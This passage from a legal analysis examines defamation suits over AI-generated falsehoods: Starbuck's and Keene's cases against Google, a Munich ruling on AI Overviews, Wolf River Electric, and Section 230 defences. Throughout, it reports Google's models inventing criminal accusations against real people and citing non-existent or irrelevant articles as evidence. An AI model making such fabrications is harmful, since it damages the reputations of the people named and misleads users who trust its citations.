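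None of these experiments tested Gemini, and their results fall far short of the evidence Starbuck needs. Even if Gemini could accurately report a tendency to generate false claims about him, that would not mean it could accurately report who caused the tendency or why. A model contains information about an executive's motives only if someone wrote about them in its training data or instructions.

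The user count has a similar problem, because a language model does not ordinarily see other people's conversations and could count users only if Google had connected it to usage records. The figure equals about one in 140 of the Gemini app's monthly users in May 2025. That seems far too many people to have asked about Starbuck, though a total built up over two years would be less surprising. Google's logs should show whether the figure is correct.

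If Google did engineer a bias against Starbuck, its training instructions, internal messages and test results should contain better evidence of it. Google publicly responded to the charge of bias by citing an independent study that, it said, found it had "the least biased LLM", according to PPC Land. But an average across many political questions would not show whether a model is biased against one man.

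### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

A week after Starbuck sued, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised his case at a Senate hearing. Gemma had falsely claimed that he had been accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that hallucinations are a known issue and that Google was working hard to reduce them.

Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive the next day about another fabrication. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma had generated a false story about her 1987 state senate campaign and a state trooper. There was no such accusation, and she ran in 1998. The links Gemma supplied as evidence led to error pages or unrelated articles. She asked Google to explain how this had happened and what steps it would take to prevent it.

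According to a second letter from Blackburn on November 19, Google answered that hallucinations are unavoidable in all language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. It also distinguished consumer products from models for developers. Blackburn replied that Gemini did not fabricate an accusation when asked the same question about her, and she argued that this proved Google already knew how to prevent the harm.

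Her comparison shows that the rate of such errors depends partly on how a company builds and deploys a model. It does not show that Google had solved the problem in Gemini, which Starbuck also blames for some of the 22 false statements. Google's point that all models hallucinate explains why a first false statement may be nobody's fault, but not why a company would be unable to do anything about a particular falsehood after a warning.

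The episode came too late to prove what Google knew in August, though it could still be evidence of what Google was able to do. American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove fault, but they allow it as proof that a fix was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

### What Google could have done after a warning

The quickest remedy is a filter outside the model that blocks any answer containing a certain name. OpenAI was using one by late 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer at certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. Such a filter also blocks accurate answers and answers about other people with the same name, and a public figure may not want to be left out of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. A narrower filter that blocks answers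 containing both Starbuck's name and words such as "assault" would still block accurate reports of this lawsuit.

Google could also have made its models check claims about living people against search results before answering. Starbuck alleges that other companies' chatbots consult credible sources in this way and refused to repeat the false accusations. An editorial in The Washington Times (2025) reported that by October 28, six days after he sued, Gemini correctly said in at least one answer that he had no criminal record. That could reflect a fix by Google or news coverage of the suit.

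Retraining a model to decline questions it has no information about is a more general solution, but it takes longer and isn't guaranteed to work, because engineers can test thousands of prompts without finding the one that brings the false claim back. Withdrawing the product from a site is certain to stop the claim there, but it also ends every legitimate use of the product on that site.

These options bear on whether Google was reckless. If Google ignored the letters when a name filter would have taken only days, a jury might infer that the people responsible did not care whether the outputs were true. If Google tried a fix and it failed, that would be good evidence against actual malice. Starbuck alleges that Google did nothing, but he can see only that the outputs continued, which would also have happened if a fix had failed.

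### Downloaded copies and the injunction

None of these measures would affect the copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded. Those copies run on developers' own computers without connecting to Google, so Google cannot correct or delete them. Blackburn wrote that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications. Google can stop distributing a version and publish a better one, but it cannot make anyone switch.

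Where Gemma was running also affects the argument about notice. If the August outputs came from Gemma in AI Studio, Google's servers generated them after both letters, and Google could have turned the model off. If they came from a downloaded copy, Google's last decision about that copy may have come before either letter. The complaint does not specify where the people typing the prompts used Gemma.

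The injunction Starbuck wants would cover only statements that a court has found defamatory, and his lawyers accept that Delaware law would require a narrow order. An order against repeating the false shooting claim might therefore not cover a newly invented crime. Even a narrow order would be hard to follow, because Google would have to "ensure" that the software never repeats a claim, and the software's answers vary. Google might be able to comply only by blocking Starbuck's name.

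On May 28, 2026, a Munich court issued a comparable order, barring Google from repeating specific false claims about two publishing companies in AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google generates AI Overviews on its own systems and can change what they display. It could do the same for Gemini if Starbuck wins, but a court could realistically control only the copies of Gemma that Google still hosts or distributes.

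## Whether the law treats chatbot output as the company's own statement

For its motion, Google assumed that AI output "can be defamatory". Adams therefore took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable, citing the "murky waters" of defamation law in this area. She also did not rule on Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for information provided by someone else, because Google had not raised it. A defendant does not normally lose such a defense by leaving it out of an early motion, so Google could still rely on it. Google could also argue that text is not anyone's statement if no human wrote or intended it.

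### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" matter for AI because a company that helped create a statement has no protection for it, even if someone else also contributed.

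Suppose a blogger wrote a post falsely claiming that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, and Google Search linked to it. Starbuck could sue the blogger, who made up the accusation, but Section 230 would protect Google, which only helped people find the post. Google would keep that protection even if Starbuck told it the post was false. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service stays protected after a warning, and most courts have followed that ruling. If Section 230 also covered the 22 statements, the legal notices would not help Starbuck.

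Gemma invented both the false accusation and the articles it cited, so Starbuck has no journalist or other author to sue instead of Google.

Eugene Volokh argued against immunity in *Large Libel Models* (2023). In a draft serialized in The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that Section 230 "likely doesn't immunize material produced by AI programs", because the company whose program composes the text is at least partly responsible for creating it. He and Bambauer took the same view of Starbuck's case in July 2026, when they discussed the ruling. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2024) is more cautious, finding that immunity depends heavily on a system's technical details. For example, a company has a better claim to immunity if its model copies a passage from a web page than if the model makes the passage up.

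### The arguments for immunity

No US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's defamatory output, and in May the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) called the issue a new battleground. Google would have to rely on older cases about websites and search engines.

It could argue first that the user is the other content provider, because the chatbot only responds to a prompt. This argument is strongest when the user supplies the accusation, for example by asking for a story in which a named man commits a crime. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for housing. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. A federal appeals court held that the site had no immunity for those questions, but that it did for whatever users chose to write in an open comment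 box. Under the case's test, a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

That test favors Starbuck. When a user's question contained a false premise, Gemma's answer added false details that weren't in the question. Gemma also produced a made-up accusation in reply to a neutral question.

Google could also argue that the model only "remixes" information from training data that other people wrote. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, this argument should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false claim did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. The article also cites Volokh's reply that human writers also rearrange words they have encountered.

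The most useful precedent for Google is probably *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), from the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. A Google search for Colin O'Kroley's name returned a preview of a legal digest in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before his name. The words came from a different case listed next to his, and he had never faced such a charge. The court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shortened someone else's text automatically, even though the result was badly misleading. Starbuck, by contrast, alleges that Google's models wrote accusations that had appeared nowhere before.

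Starbuck's case on this point is weakest for the four statements about the January 6 riot. The false claim that he was there had been in the news since his suit against Meta, so Google might find earlier text that contained it. But an article reporting that a chatbot falsely linked him to the riot does not provide the information that he was there.

A third argument is that a language model is a neutral tool, which handles every subject in the same way and has no stake in what it generates about Starbuck. Courts have accepted this argument for tools that sort or display what users post, such as Yelp's star ratings, but have recently become less willing to do so. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. Delaware's state courts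 do not have to follow that decision, and other federal courts have disagreed with its approach. But if choosing someone else's video can count as a company's own speech, writing a new paragraph should count even more easily. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in a nonbinding remark at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he suggested that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting content and that Section 230 does not protect it.

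Section 230 looks like a weak defense to most of the 22 statements, but it might help Google with any output where the chat logs show that the user supplied the accusation.

### Statements that nobody intended

Even without Section 230, Google could argue that a hallucination is not an assertion by anyone, because the model has no belief to convey and no employee chose to accuse Starbuck of anything. On this view, his complaint is about a malfunction and does not belong in defamation law.

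The usual reply is that defamation law looks at what readers reasonably understand, and that a company answers for what its product tells them. Courts have long separated the meaning of a statement from the intention behind it. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), an English newspaper had published a humorous sketch about the misbehavior of an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones. Some acquaintances of a real barrister with that name thought the sketch was about him. The House of Lords upheld his award, which did not depend on whether the newspaper had meant him. American law has since added a requirement of fault, which is why Starbuck must prove actual malice. The lack of human intent therefore supports Google's case about what it knew, but it is a poor argument that Google did not make the statement.

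In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the tribunal made the airline pay in the resulting refund dispute. The case was a small claim for negligent misrepresentation rather than defamation, so it is useful mainly as an example of how a judge might respond to the argument.

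This argument is also in tension with the free-speech protection AI companies may want. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh accepts that AI programs are not engaged in "self-expression", but he thinks their output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*. A company that claims this protection for itself will find it harder to say that the output is somebody else's, or nobody's. That may help explain why OpenAI and Google did not use anti-SLAPP laws in *Walters* and in Wolf River Electric's suit, a question raised in Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. Those laws let a defendant ask a court to strike claims that chill its speech early in a case, and defamation defendants routinely invoke them. To use them, the companies would have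 had to present the output as their own speech.

### *Keene v. Google*

Courts have said more about Google's AI Overviews. On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago partly denied Google's motion to dismiss James Keene's case. Reason quotes the opinion at length.

Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. He then helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. According to Keene, AI Overviews falsely stated in May and June 2025 that he was serving life without parole, with one version adding that the sentence was for murdering three women and another that he was imprisoned at Butner, North Carolina. Hall is serving a life sentence, so the software had probably attributed details about Hall to Keene. The Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the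 false statements.

Google argued that Overviews carry a warning that they "may include mistakes" and that users could check the linked page. Durkin would not consider the warning yet, because it was not in the complaint and Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no warning. He also found that Google's cases did not support the idea that a link to a correct source cancels out a false statement. He reasoned that many people would never open the link because nothing in the Overview gave them a reason to doubt it.

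Google also described Overviews as a "starting point" from which users can "dig deeper". Volokh discusses a similar argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, that AI output can be a valuable first attempt at research even if some of it is wrong. He considers this perhaps the strongest argument for protecting AI companies. Durkin thought the citations had the opposite effect, since they suggest that the software has already done the research.

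Durkin's ruling could help either side in Delaware. He distinguished *Walters* partly because a journalist who asks a chatbot to produce a piece of work differs from someone who types a name into Google Search and expects facts. Google can point out that Starbuck is suing over chatbots, not search. But his reasoning about citations applies at least as well to outputs that attributed invented accusations to *Rolling Stone* and NBC News.

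Durkin let Keene proceed on three of the four Overviews. The fourth stated that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to the truth about his 1997 plea, although the conviction was later expunged.

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that Google repeated the false claim about Butner in June 2026, a year after he first complained, and that in July an Overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". He says he never sold guns. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the complaint's first page and for what appears to be $250 million further on, without explaining the difference. Google had not responded as of mid-October.

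### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further and held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. The regional court in Munich issued the judgment, LG München I (2026), on May 28 in a case brought by a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It falsely connected the publishers with unrelated companies and claimed that they lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. One of the sources it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention either publisher.

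Google argued that it had only displayed information from other websites. The court disagreed because the Overview answered the question in its own words, organized the answer under its own headings and added advice on what to do. Above all, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results.

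German courts usually hold a search engine liable only if it fails to act after someone reports an obvious violation. They reason that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to Overviews, because people can easily search without them and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The court also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, there would be a gap in the law, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. Starbuck would be in the same position if Section 230 protected Google.

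At the hearing, Google's lawyers said users know that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly", in DW's translation. The court replied that the Overview itself gave no sign of being unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if everyone had to check every link.

After attributing the text to Google, the court gave it less free-speech protection than a person's opinion would receive. Some of the claims counted as opinions under German law, which protects even harsh ones. But an algorithm produced them and they did not express anyone's convictions, so the court treated them mainly as part of Google's business. This is harder on AI companies than Volokh's position, because it holds Google responsible for the output as its own without giving it the full protection a human speaker would have.

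The court rejected part of the publishers' request. It refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because they had not shown it to be false, and another claim that did not appear in either Overview.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The theory could persuade an American judge on the question of authorship, because the German court had to decide whether the text was Google's or someone else's, as a court applying Section 230 would. The same result would be harder to reach in an American court. The publishers sought an injunction, which requires no fault under German law, and Google had to show that several of the damaging claims were true, whereas Starbuck has to prove actual malice.

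The ruling is also only interim. Google announced an appeal on June 12 and said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal appears to have been published by early December.

### Wolf River Electric and the record on damages

The court in Wolf River Electric's suit against Google has not decided whether the AI's output is Google's own statement. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google that it had settled a suit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The claim was false, as the government had never sued the company. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages cited in the AI Overview contained the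 claim. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the claim was untrue.

The only significant ruling so far is about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court on January 9, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Google had 30 days to move the case once it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake. A letter served with the complaint in March listed Wolf River's 2024 losses as $24.7 million, so Google was almost two months late. Wolf River has since estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. There appear to be no published reports of a later ruling.

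Volokh thinks Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company doesn't seem to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. A private plaintiff can generally win compensation by proving negligence, without showing that anyone at Google knew the statement was false.

As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and no award appears to have been reported since. Few such suits have been filed. In June 2026, Volokh counted the eighth and ninth in the country in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*. OpenAI won *Walters*, and Meta settled with Starbuck before any ruling. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Bing had confused an aerospace educator with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name, and a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024.

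The plaintiffs in the two suits from June allege that AI summaries of real documents overstated the accusations in them, a common complaint against newspapers (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). An AI company has more arguments available in such a case because it can compare the output with a document that someone else wrote. Google has no such document for the fabricated accusations against Starbuck.
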